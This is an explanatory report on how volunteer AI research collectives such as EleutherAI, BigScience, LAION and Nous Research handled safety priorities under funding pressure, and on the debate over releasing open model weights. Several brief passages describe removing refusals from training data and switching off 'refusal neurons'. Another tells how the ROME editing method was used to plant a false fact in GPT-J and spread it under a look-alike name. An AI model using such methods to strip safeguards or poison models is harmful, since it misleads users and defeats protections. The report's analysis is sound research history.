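# How volunteer AI research collectives kept or lost their safety priorities under funding pressure

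## What is a volunteer AI research collective, and how can we tell whether it kept a safety priority?

A volunteer AI research collective is a research group, open to outsiders, in which unpaid people who coordinate online do most of the work. These groups began to appear in 2020, mostly on public chat servers, and built large AI models and data sets with computing power donated by companies and public institutions. The best known is EleutherAI, whose members said that reducing the dangers of advanced AI was a main reason for building such models. Other groups had other aims. Nearly all of them came to need more hardware or money than volunteers could supply, so their history bears on whether a group can keep its purpose when its funders may not share it.

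### Models, processors and weights

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) is, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of numbers, which are set during training rather than written by hand. During training, the computer runs real text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the actual one, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. GPT-3, the model that the company OpenAI announced in 2020 and that EleutherAI set out to copy, has 175 billion parameters.

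Each shift is simple arithmetic, but training takes a great many of them. EleutherAI's second retrospective, which covers mid-2021 to the end of 2022, reports that its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Ordinary chips are far too slow for this, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once. A large model does not fit into one GPU's memory, so its developers have to spread it over many GPUs and link them with very fast connections.

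Even adjusting a finished model takes a lot of computing power. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes how Nous Research retrained Llama 3.1, a model published by Meta. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, needed at least seven machines with eight GPUs each. The final run used 128 GPUs for about sixteen hours, a total of 2,086 GPU-hours. It went four times through a data set of about 390 million tokens, a tiny amount of text compared with the 400 billion tokens used to train GPT-NeoX-20B. Hobbyists do not own such machines, so the collectives depended on compute sponsorship, meaning processor time given to a group in place of money.

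Parameters are also called weights, and a model has open weights when its makers publish those numbers so that anyone can run or alter it. A company that offers a model only through its own website can change it or switch it off. By contrast, CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission from a European think tank, warns that nobody can recall published weights and that users can easily remove the safeguards. A group that worries about safety therefore can't reverse a decision to release them. Data sets are a little easier to correct because their makers can take them down and issue a new version, although this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

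Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, lets anyone open a set of chat rooms, called a "server", for free. A server could take the place of a laboratory because this research is done with code and remote processors, which people can use from home, although Discord does not provide the processors (GPUs). The chat log served as a shared notebook. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) report in *EleutherAI* that the early members were largely software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, and that newcomers could read a project's past discussion before offering to help.

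### The four collectives

EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. A year later, EleutherAI (2021) still called it "our little hobby project". It became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now lists 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, so the word "volunteer" fits its first two and a half years better than its present.

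BigScience was designed to be temporary, and ran from January 2021 to a closing workshop in May 2022. It grew out of a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), its founding members were French language-technology researchers and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *BigScience* (2022), Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, who took part in the project, count over 1,200 people who registered and 365 whose contributions they could trace. The project released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, in July 2022.

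LAION, short for Large-scale AI Open Network, is best known for its data sets. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher, ran it with a small team of volunteers from his suburban house near Hamburg. *LAION-5B* (2022) introduced its main data set, 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions, which companies used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *LAION Roars* puts the cost of assembling it at roughly $10,000. LAION also had ties to institutional research. Helmholtz (2023) reports that two of its co-founders work at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and trained models on the public machine there.

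Nous Research retrains models that other companies have published and releases the results under the name Hermes. Co-founder Karan Malhotra told Schwartz (2025, *Crypto VC giant Paradigm makes $50 million bet on decentralized AI startup*) that it started in 2022 as a group of volunteers who had met on Discord and similar sites. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) gives the year as 2023, perhaps counting from the company's founding. Of the four groups, Nous has moved furthest from volunteer work, and venture investors now own part of it.

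### Three things that people call safety

When EleutherAI's members spoke of safety, they chiefly meant alignment, research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, even when those systems are more capable than people. This research is motivated by the fear of a catastrophe in which a very capable system has the wrong goal and nobody can correct it. EleutherAI called alignment one of the most important problems of our lifetime, if not the most important, and said safety research had been "a primary motivation" from the start. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs, counts as safety research here to the extent that it might reveal a wrong goal in time to correct it.

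BigScience and LAION were mostly concerned with present harms, such as models that repeat the prejudices in their training text or data sets that lead users to abusive images. Akiki and colleagues describe BigScience's ethical charter, tests of fairness, a week in which 30 legal scholars studied the relevant law, and a licence that addresses harmful uses. LAION published scores with its data set that flag pornographic or toxic material. Phang and colleagues wrote that such groups gave "little to no focus" to technical alignment and existential risk. They belonged to EleutherAI and were setting their own group apart, so the remark calls for some caution, but it broadly fits Akiki and colleagues' account of BigScience. LAION is harder to classify because in March 2023 Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, asked for an international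 body to coordinate large-scale AI research and its safety, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

Nous Research gives priority to user control. It describes its models as "user-aligned" and "neutrally aligned", meaning that they are aligned to the user's intentions rather than the maker's. Teknium and colleagues argue that a model on its own can do very little in the world, that guardrails therefore belong in the larger system around it, and that building them into the model closes off lines of thought in advance. They accordingly removed refusals from their training data. The position has limits, since RefusalBench, a test in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), scores a model higher for refusing less often except in three categories of harm.

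These meanings conflict. Someone who cares about user control would see deleting refusals from training data as progress, while someone who cares about abusive content would see it as the loss of a safeguard. Alignment researchers could take either side, since reliable obedience is part of what they want from a model, but one of their fears is a model that obeys anyone.

The four groups therefore cannot all be judged by the same standard. Mission drift is a gradual change in what an organisation does, away from its stated purpose, and a group cannot drift from a purpose it never had. Nous, for example, might stay entirely true to its own idea of safety while doing nothing about catastrophic risk. Whether a group kept its aim is a separate question from whether that aim covered the most serious dangers.

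### Signs of a safety priority

A safety priority is a stated aim of reducing harm from AI that shows in what a group staffs, funds, publishes and declines to release. The statement alone is weak evidence, because it is easy to make and a group under pressure has good reason to leave an old one on its website. People, compute, published work and withheld releases are harder to fake, though each can still mislead.

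Staffing is the easiest sign to observe from outside. If the people who work on safety leave and nobody replaces them, the group has lost that priority, regardless of its mission statement. EleutherAI admitted that something close to this happened in 2022, when many of its alignment researchers left and their departure made it hard for the group to do alignment work other than interpretability. But it is hard to measure what share of a volunteer group works on safety. BigScience had either 1,200 participants or 365, depending on whether registering counts as participating, and EleutherAI had no formal membership.

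Compute is the scarce resource, so how a group divides it among projects should show what the group values. Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI released in December 2022 for studying how models change during training, is a fairly clear case of compute being used for interpretability. GPT-NeoX-20B is a less clear case, because a model that could support safety research is weak evidence of a safety priority until someone does the research. Its developers saved partially trained versions for later analysis and offered them to anyone who asked, but by the time of the second retrospective they had received "zero serious requests".

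We have to read a collective's published work, not just count it, to judge whether it kept a safety priority. EleutherAI reports over 200 papers, but much of that work is on other subjects, such as mathematical reasoning and protein structure. A collective's research methods aren't a reliable guide to its priorities either. Nous Research's blog presents an interpretability technique for finding the neurons behind a model's behaviour, but its example is refusal, and the technique can switch those neurons off.

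The last sign is a delayed or refused release. It is the most telling of the four because holding something back is a sacrifice for groups that exist to publish. In December 2023, after researchers at Stanford reported that LAION's main data set contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION (2023) announced a safety review. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version the following August, and 404 Media reported that 2,236 links had been removed. This is good evidence that LAION would make a sacrifice for safety once outsiders had found a problem, but poor evidence that it was cautious beforehand.

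A delay may also have nothing to do with safety. EleutherAI says its first language models sat in storage for months before their release in March 2021 because members had forgotten about them. In other cases, the record probably understates restraint, because a group that has good reasons to suppress an infohazard (true information whose spread could cause harm) will seldom publicize that it did so.

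### How funding can change priorities

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) is the standard account of dependence on a supplier. They argued that no organisation produces everything it needs, and that whoever controls a resource it needs gains some power over it. That power grows with the importance of the resource, the supplier's freedom to give or withhold it, and the lack of alternatives. A collective that trains large models on one donor's GPUs is heavily dependent by all three measures.

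A supplier can have this effect without wanting anything in return. BigScience got its computer time from a public body with no product to sell, yet Akiki and colleagues report that the machine's availability set the deadline for preparing the training text. Work on data governance, which was meant to make the project responsible, should have come before data collection, but the schedule forced much of it to happen at the same time, "with more or less success".

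Sponsors can also shape a group by choosing which of its projects to support, without anyone having to compromise. Suppose members propose ten projects and a donor supplies machines for the four it likes. Every member may keep the same convictions, but the group's output shifts towards the donor's taste. Sociologists who study philanthropy call this channelling. Channelling is difficult to detect when the donor and the group want the same thing, as EleutherAI and its sponsor CoreWeave did in 2021 over the publication of weights. The best evidence for it would be a list of the projects that never got machines, but groups rarely keep one.

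Volunteers leave for paid jobs because of opportunity cost. Each month a volunteer spends learning to train large models raises the salary they give up by staying. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI wrote that it was teaching skills worth "hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and then asking people to use them for free. A collective's priorities change if the members who care most about safety are also the most employable, or are the first to leave for some other reason. Former members can still continue the safety work elsewhere, even if the collective drops it. Leo Gao took an alignment research agenda to OpenAI, and Connor Leahy founded Conjecture, a spin-out (an organisation that members of a collective set up to do work they had begun or planned there).

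Goal displacement, the last of the four, occurs when a means becomes an end. Robert Michels described it in *Political Parties* (1911), a study of European socialist parties, especially the German one. Leaders built party organizations to change society, then grew cautious about changing society because it might endanger those organizations. Robert Merton generalized the idea in a 1940 essay on officials who follow rules so faithfully that they lose sight of what the rules are for. In a collective, the means is the large model. Training one brings far more users, press coverage and sponsors than the safety research that was supposed to follow.

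EleutherAI said in 2021 that building large models was "never our final ambition", only a first step towards the research its members wanted to do. So it was not inventing a purpose after the event when it wrote in its second retrospective that "this was always the plan". But people can sincerely restate a goal for years while doing something else, so only a collective's conduct can show whether it kept a safety priority.

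| How funding acts | What to expect if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one supplier | The group's plans follow the supplier's dates and needs; safety work shrinks when the supplier withdraws | The group turns the supplier down, or loses it and carries on much as before |
| Sponsors' choice of projects | Projects that are useful to a sponsor get machines, and safety proposals without such a use stay on paper | Sponsors pay for safety work that brings them no visible gain |
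| Loss of unpaid people to paid jobs | Members leave after a success that makes them employable, and safety work stops when its people go | Safety work fades while its people are still there, or does not resume once there are salaries |
| Means that become ends | The group goes on training larger models after others have published comparable ones | The group stops, and uses existing models for research it had named beforehand |

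The table leaves out the possibility that money can push towards safety as well as away from it. EleutherAI credits Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, with critical support in late 2022, when EleutherAI's members turned to interpretability. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to funding. By the end of that year, other groups had published models as large as GPT-3, and some of EleutherAI's change of course may have been a response to that.

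### What the evidence cannot settle

This report covers four collectives and a handful of companies that their members founded. They differ in country, legal form, size and purpose as well as in funding, so almost any contrast between two of them has several possible explanations. Nobody assigned sponsors at random, and there is no comparison group of collectives that did the same work without sponsors. The choice of sponsor may also be an effect of changing priorities rather than their cause, since a group that is already losing interest in alignment will look for backers who do not mind. Groups that fell apart early tend not to write retrospectives, so the record overrepresents those that coped.

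Most of the accounts come from people with a stake in the projects they describe. EleutherAI wrote both of its retrospectives, in a joking style that makes some admissions more candid and others harder to interpret. Three of the seven people who wrote the BigScience study worked at Hugging Face, which hosted the project. Their survey of participants was favourable, with almost 70% of respondents saying they would join a follow-up. But only 24 people took part, about 2% of those who had registered, and participants who had left disappointed were presumably the least likely to respond.

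An outsider can check when a model came out, what a paper is about, who works where, and whether a data set went offline without taking anyone's word for it. Because EleutherAI tends to work in public channels, outsiders can check more than usual, including arguments about particular decisions. Phang and colleagues note that LAION did a substantial part of its research on a second, private server, and that only participants could read BigScience's discussions. For those groups, and for any company's dealings with its investors, outsiders usually have to rely on the decision-makers' own account of their reasons.

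## Why did people worried about AI risk release large language models?

The founders of EleutherAI feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, yet in 2021 and 2022 they published the weights of four language models for anyone to run or retrain. They reasoned that companies would build such models anyway, and that safety researchers outside those companies needed large models to study. Critics with the same fears replied that nobody could undo the releases and that they would speed up the race to build more capable AI.

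### Connor Leahy's copy of GPT-2

The dispute is older than EleutherAI. OpenAI introduced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". In a staged release over the next nine months, it published larger and larger versions, ending with the full 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) argued that staged release, combined with sharing models privately with partners, could become a foundation of responsible publication. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, notes that AI researchers routinely share their software, so OpenAI was departing from the custom of its field.

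Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich when he wrote *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). It describes how he copied GPT-2 with about 200 hours of work, €600 to €800 in cloud fees and a week of training on processors that Google lent him. He posted his code and two smaller models, and promised to release the full one on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

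Leahy published his case for releasing his copy of GPT-2 on 6 June 2019, but announced on 13 June that he would keep it to himself. In *Addendum* (2019), he also admitted that the copy was poor. He had let test data mix with training data, and had shown off samples from a half-trained model. OpenAI then helped him properly measure the copy's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose from at each step, so lower is better. On three standard tests, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, while Leahy's copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29.

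Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous than the smallest one OpenAI had already published. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly as a gesture of cooperation. He released it that November, about a week after OpenAI released the original. By then, withholding the full model would have done little good. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports a survey in which people rated the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half the size that OpenAI had published in August.

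Critics have since called Leahy inconsistent. He withheld a weak model in 2019, led a project to publish a far larger one, and then co-founded Conjecture, a company that keeps its work private by default. His view of how dangerous particular models were changed less than these decisions suggest, since he never proposed publishing a model stronger than one a company already had. He changed his mind more about the importance of precedent. In June 2019 he withheld a nearly harmless model to set an example, but by 2021 he no longer thought that setting an example was enough reason to withhold one.

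### The case for release

In EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), the group gave three reasons for its plan to publish a model like GPT-3. In its retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI added a point about companies' incentives. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, then defended the largest release at length. Put together, the argument has six steps:

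1. The first dangerously capable AI may be a scaled-up version of existing language models, so research on existing models is useful preparation.
2. Some of that research requires a large model's weights, because interpretability researchers have to look inside it and because some abilities appear only in large models.
3. Models of GPT-3's size can't cause a catastrophe. GPT-3 had been in use for a year without one.
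4. Well-funded groups will build such models whatever EleutherAI does. More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple the method was.
5. Companies have incentives to play down risks and to discourage outsiders from looking for them.
6. The research that a release makes possible is therefore worth more than the misuse and the faster competition that it causes.

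The first five steps are empirical, although nobody could fully test the first in 2021. The sixth also depends on a value judgement about how much spam, fraud and competition to accept in return for a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. EleutherAI did not say how it arrived at 99%, so the figure reflects its members' confidence in the view rather than a measurement.

There was good evidence that others would build large models. *OpenGPT-2* (2019) describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling replicated GPT-2 and released the result. They argued that a great many other people could do the same. EleutherAI named six large models from other groups. Two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, came out before the GPT-3 paper, so the trend was already under way and the paper can't have prompted those two. Chinese and South Korean groups announced models of about GPT-3's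 size in spring 2021. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, Leahy said that the trend would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

EleutherAI went further and wrote that if volunteers could build such a model, "just about anyone can". This was an exaggeration. Leahy estimated in a 2022 podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, that two years earlier only a few dozen people had really known how to build one, all of them at large corporations. Companies that did build models also rarely gave them away. Of the dozens of large language models that Black and colleagues counted in early 2022, nearly all were sold through a website, shared on request or kept private. The fourth step therefore supports the claim that governments and rich companies would get the technology, but not that everyone else would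 get it just as soon.

EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1% of users would cause more than 99% of the harm and could afford to train their own models, so it thought misuse by everyone else mattered little. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and said that society would have to learn to cope with fake writing as it had with fake pictures. The guess is plausible for state propaganda but less so for spam and petty fraud, because many people with small budgets do both, and a free model makes both cheaper.

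The evidence about companies' incentives was thinner but not negligible. VentureBeat pointed out that Google had recently fired Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, reportedly in part over a paper on large language models. EleutherAI also accused companies of the opposite, exaggerating the danger of public access so that they could charge for a model and call the charge a safety measure. Both accusations could be true, since a company may gain by playing down the risks of its own product and exaggerating those of a free one. Black and colleagues complained that people who opposed release wanted to stop others from using the models but did not propose to give them up themselves.

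Leahy also gave an economic reason in a podcast interview. Training a large model is very expensive, but running experiments on a finished one costs orders of magnitude less. A group that paid for training once could therefore make research possible for many people who could never have afforded the training themselves. He called this "an arbitrage opportunity".

### What EleutherAI released

| Model | Release | Parameters | Size of GPT-3 (175 billion) relative to it |
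|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | March 2021 | 1.3 billion | 135 times |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 65 times |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion | 29 times |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 9 times |

The last column makes the models look weaker than they were. EleutherAI announced that GPT-J-6B performed about as well as Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold access to. So by June 2021 anyone could download a model close in performance to a commercial one, though not to OpenAI's best.

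Stella Biderman, the lead scientist on GPT-NeoX-20B, later said in a statement submitted to the US Senate that three of the group's models had each been the largest open-source language model when released. Phang and colleagues make a narrower claim for the earlier models. They compare them only with other English GPT-type models, and exclude an older one with 11 billion parameters that performed badly.

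According to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*, EleutherAI's goal had been to match the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Leahy thought the model might be ready by August 2021. The retrospective of July 2021 reports that the code could already handle that size "and beyond", but that a worldwide shortage of GPUs was holding the project up. The group would have published a model nearly nine times larger than GPT-NeoX-20B if it had been able to train one, so the modest size of GPT-NeoX-20B is not a sign of caution.

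EleutherAI's promises of restraint allowed these releases. In 2021 the group said that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, and gave one quadrillion parameters as an example. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the promise ruled out nothing that the group could conceivably have built. In 2022 Leahy wrote, more strictly, that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the state of the art. Even this would strictly have allowed a copy of GPT-3, because the state of the art included private models and OpenAI already had the original. The promise also did not stop the group from extending the limit of what the public could download, which each main release did.

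### The case against release

In 2023 two anonymous critics of Leahy reported that several people in AI safety had privately warned him that an open-source collective would be hard to control. They named one, Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety. No record of the conversation is public, so its wording and date are unknown. The worry was probably that even if the founders were careful about what they published, they could not make everyone else do the same, and people could join the server, learn to train large models there and then leave to do it elsewhere.

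Members of EleutherAI conceded much of this. Phang and colleagues wrote that they thought seriously about major releases but could not examine every public discussion as closely, and had to trust the community's norms. Leahy said in 2022 that some other groups loosely tied to EleutherAI believed in publishing everything, and that he strongly disagreed with them.

In the group's defence, Leahy said that its members had discovered at least two ways of making models more capable before anyone else, and had kept both quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning first. EleutherAI later published that idea. Outsiders can't easily check his account, but if it is right, even a very open group can sometimes keep ideas secret, at least when only a few members have noticed them.

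A second worry was that open releases would speed up competition. EleutherAI published its training code and data as well as its weights, and these save a competitor months of work. Black and colleagues mention in a footnote that the developers of Jurassic-1 had confirmed that they trained it on the Pile, EleutherAI's collection of text. Jurassic-1 was a commercial model from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and with 178 billion parameters it was slightly larger than GPT-3. So a safety-minded group's data helped a new company build a model of that size in 2021, before the group had done so itself.

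Black and colleagues argued that the most aggressive developers already had better models and would learn little from GPT-NeoX-20B. They thought the most important knowledge was that making models larger worked, which OpenAI had already revealed in 2020. They also expected poorer researchers to gain more from the release than rich companies, and this was a key reason they released the model.

*Publication decisions for large language models*, a study on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that if OpenAI had published the code for training GPT-3, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months earlier, with a 90% confidence interval of one to six months. Meta would have finished OPT-175B, its own model of GPT-3's size, only two weeks earlier. These are one person's judgements, but they support the claim that experienced companies gain least from openness. They also suggest that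 newcomers with money and little experience, such as AI21 Labs, gain most. Newcomers like these expand a race from three companies to ten.

EleutherAI seems to have brought forward public access to models of this size by months rather than years, based on a rough comparison of release dates. Meta published a model slightly larger than GPT-J-6B about six months after GPT-J-6B came out, and models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B about three months after GPT-NeoX-20B did. EleutherAI's effect would be larger if its example helped persuade Meta to publish.

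The remaining objection is that a release is permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. The publisher also cannot know everything a model will be able to do, because other people will keep retraining it and finding better ways to prompt it. EleutherAI treated a year of GPT-3 use without harm as evidence that models of this size were safe. But OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 throughout that year, so the record was weaker evidence of what people would do with their own copies of a model's weights.

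EleutherAI's best reply is that the permanence of a release matters only if the model might turn out to be very dangerous, and that these models were too weak for that. So far this has held up. People have surely used the models for spam, but no catastrophe has followed, and far better models have long since replaced them for most purposes. Leahy said in 2022 that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", although he did not think it was.

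The same anonymous critics argued that EleutherAI could at least have given vetted researchers early access before publishing to everyone, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. This would have delayed the public release by a few months and set a precedent for caution. Somebody would have had to do the vetting, and the hobbyists and students whom EleutherAI most wanted to help would have been the most likely to fail it. But they would have had to wait only a few months, so that drawback is small, and the critics seem to me to be right.

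### Did safety researchers need the weights?

The whole case depends on the second step, because if safety researchers could have done the same work without EleutherAI's models, the group took its risks for nothing. Black and colleagues wrote that the benefits were "not hypothetical" and cited seven works that earlier public models had made possible. But the list is a weaker defence of EleutherAI in particular than it looks. One of the seven, a 2020 blog post on reading a model's intermediate predictions, used GPT-2 and appeared before EleutherAI had released anything. Another is about image data sets.

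The best-known study on the list is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues. They wanted to know where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. First they ran the model normally and recorded its internal signals. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answered "Seattle". Finally they repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one of the original signals each time, to see which ones brought back the right answer. These were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Their editing method, ROME, made a small, calculated change to the weights of one such layer and could make the model treat a false statement as true, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

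This work could not be done through a company's website, because the researchers had to read and overwrite the model's internal signals and then alter its weights. But they did most of the tracing on GPT-2, which OpenAI had published, and used EleutherAI's GPT-J to show that the editing also worked on a larger model. Without EleutherAI, they would probably have made the same discovery but had less reason to believe that it generalized. In a follow-up paper, they changed thousands of facts at once in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. The method can also be misused. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used it to plant a false fact in a copy of GPT-J, then uploaded the copy under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name to show how easily a tampered model could spread.

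*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and colleagues, is more closely related to the fear of catastrophe. They asked whether a model's internal signals could show that a statement is true even when the model's output contradicts it, which would help people catch a deceptive system. They gave each model pairs of opposite answers to the same question and searched its signals for a pattern that marked one answer in each pair as true and the other as false. Across six models, including GPT-J, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than simply asking the models. Reading the internal signals required access to the weights, but the five models other than GPT-J came from other groups.

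The training data mattered more to other researchers. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave EleutherAI's models the openings of passages from the Pile and checked whether the models continued them word for word. Larger models did so more often, and GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. Black and colleagues describe a study by Razeghi and others, who found that GPT-J was much better at sums when the numbers appeared often in the Pile. This suggests that it was partly remembering answers rather than calculating them. Neither group could have done this work on GPT-3, because OpenAI kept its training data private. Few other groups released their training data as EleutherAI did, and these studies are the clearest evidence for its argument.

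Some safety research didn't need a model's weights. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, Stephanie Lin and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J series were less truthful than smaller ones. They needed only the models' answers, which a company could have supplied. Some of the research that Black and colleagues proposed didn't need weights either. For example, getting a model to write out its reasoning takes only a prompt.

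In 2022 Leahy recalled that some alignment researchers had told him to use GPT-2 and challenged him to name three experiments that required a larger model. He replied that he could, but that the real benefit came from building large models and studying them closely without knowing in advance what one would find. This is a reasonable defence of exploratory research, but it is very hard to refute and would justify training a model of almost any size.

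Publishing a model's weights does not give everyone access to it. Black and colleagues noted that running GPT-NeoX-20B took two high-end gaming GPUs or one professional card, and that retraining it took far more. Outside researchers got real use out of these releases, but mostly from the smaller models and the data, so the largest model, which carried the most risk, is the hardest to justify as necessary.

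### The argument in 2026

As predicted, others went on to build and publish such models. BigScience released BLOOM, which is slightly larger than GPT-3, in July 2022, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024 is more than twice GPT-3's size. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a model like GPT-2 at about $20. As of 2026, companies in the United States and China publish the weights of models that write software and carry out long tasks on their own. The public would have strong open models today even if EleutherAI had released nothing.

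The need for access no longer justifies releasing large language models as EleutherAI did in 2021, because safety researchers can now download models that companies have paid to train. Companies that publish weights usually withhold the training data and partially trained versions, but EleutherAI's later Pythia models provide both. EleutherAI still says that it wants to keep the study of such models from being "restricted to a handful of companies", but it can now pursue that aim without publishing anything near the limit of what AI can do.

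The third step, that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, has held up worst. It was a claim about models of GPT-3's size, and it does not cover systems that can act for hours without supervision. Willison's post discusses an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Clark likened such decisions to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was too early, but that does not make the same caution wrong for a stronger model. Black and colleagues wrote that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". A company that wants to use that argument today would have to show that its own model is too weak to do great harm, which is much harder than it was in 2022.

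## How did EleutherAI make decisions without formal members, managers or pay?

EleutherAI's case for publishing its models depended on judging how dangerous each one was and what researchers could do with it. Until late 2022, the group had no board, paid staff or list of members, so nobody was formally responsible for those judgements. In practice, a handful of founders and heavy contributors made the major decisions, while anyone keen enough to start a project could make the smaller ones.

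### Who belonged and who led

According to Phang and colleagues, people became members of EleutherAI by considering themselves members. Everyone could read every channel on its Discord server except a few private ones for administration and moderation. Many members never worked on a project and came only to talk.

In its *FAQ* from late 2020 and early 2021, EleutherAI called its structure flat but explained who ran what. Leahy had set its "alignment vision and general direction". Stella Biderman coordinated the projects, Leo Gao led work on the Pile, and Sid Black led model training. Each project also had its own leader. Another early page, *Get Involved*, lists the same four as the people to ask about how to help.

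These four had influence because they did much of the work and because large projects needed scarce hardware. The first models ran on Google processors that Leahy could still use after making his copy of GPT-2, and Black handled offers of more hardware. Phang and colleagues report that members could request a share of the group's processors, but not who approved the requests or on what grounds. The leaders could withhold help but couldn't forbid anything, because the group's training code had an open licence. A member they turned down could copy it and carry on elsewhere.

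### How GPT-NeoX-20B got made

A typical project began when someone read a new paper and suggested trying something similar. That person usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers in the chat and asked for some of the shared computing power. A busy project might get its own channel, where other people could follow it and offer help, and its members announced the result to the whole server. GPT-NeoX-20B developed roughly this way over nineteen months.

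EleutherAI started as a joke on 3 July 2020, when Leahy posted a link to a paper on another Discord server and suggested giving OpenAI "a run for their money". Gao replied, "this but unironically", and they soon had a server of their own. Members were still running trials in late October. They had briefly run models with up to 100 billion parameters, but had fully trained none larger than 1.3 billion. Volunteers found work to do through a channel called #gpt-neo and a public list of coding tasks. The model needed far more hardware than the group had, so it asked an outside company, CoreWeave, which agreed in January 2021 to supply GPUs.

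The machines were ready only in the second half of 2021. EleutherAI recalls that members completed their final readiness checks and then started training "without any dissenting responses at the time". That lack of dissent is the closest thing to a vote in its account of the project. The checks seem to have been about hardware and code, and even there they missed that nobody had planned enough storage for the partially trained versions. The run crashed more than once as a result.

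Members also left the live charts of the training run public, without announcing them, to see who would notice. As far as they could tell, the first to notice was an anonymous 4chan user, whom everyone else on the message board ignored for over a week. Phang and colleagues argue that public work gets better quality control because many people can spot mistakes. But that is true only if somebody is looking, and people worried about AI risk had no particular reason to watch the charts.

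EleutherAI had meant to publish the model at the end of 2021 but kept training it because it was still improving. It stopped in late January, then told the whole server and the public that it would release the weights a week later, on 9 February. By its own account, it was then "stuck with" the date, whether or not it was ready. Members spent the week working on benchmarks and finishing a draft of the paper in which Black and colleagues defended the release.

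A safety objection would have been easiest to act on before training started, when the members were asking one another whether to go ahead. By the last week, acting on one would have meant breaking a public promise. The leaders had argued the general case for release long before, so they may have thought there was little left to discuss. But apart from the rule against surpassing the state of the art, they described no test that a finished model had to pass, and they named nobody to apply one.

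### Where objections made a difference

Objections changed what went into the Pile. Members considered adding chat logs from Discord but decided against it, mainly because the people who wrote them might not expect or want this. They also dropped Literotica, a collection of erotic stories, and the Congressional Record, which transcribes debates in the US Congress. Alan D. Thompson (2021), a writer on AI, reprinted the recollections of a contributor who had argued hard for Literotica and had seen no problem with the Congressional Record either. The contributor changed their mind after a colleague explained that black people could not vote for about three-quarters of US history, so the transcripts were bound to contain a lot of extreme racism.

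People who raised a concern about harm could prevail by argument alone, at least when the project's leaders shared the concern and would lose little by acting on it. The Congressional Record was at most 15 gigabytes, while the finished Pile was more than 800.

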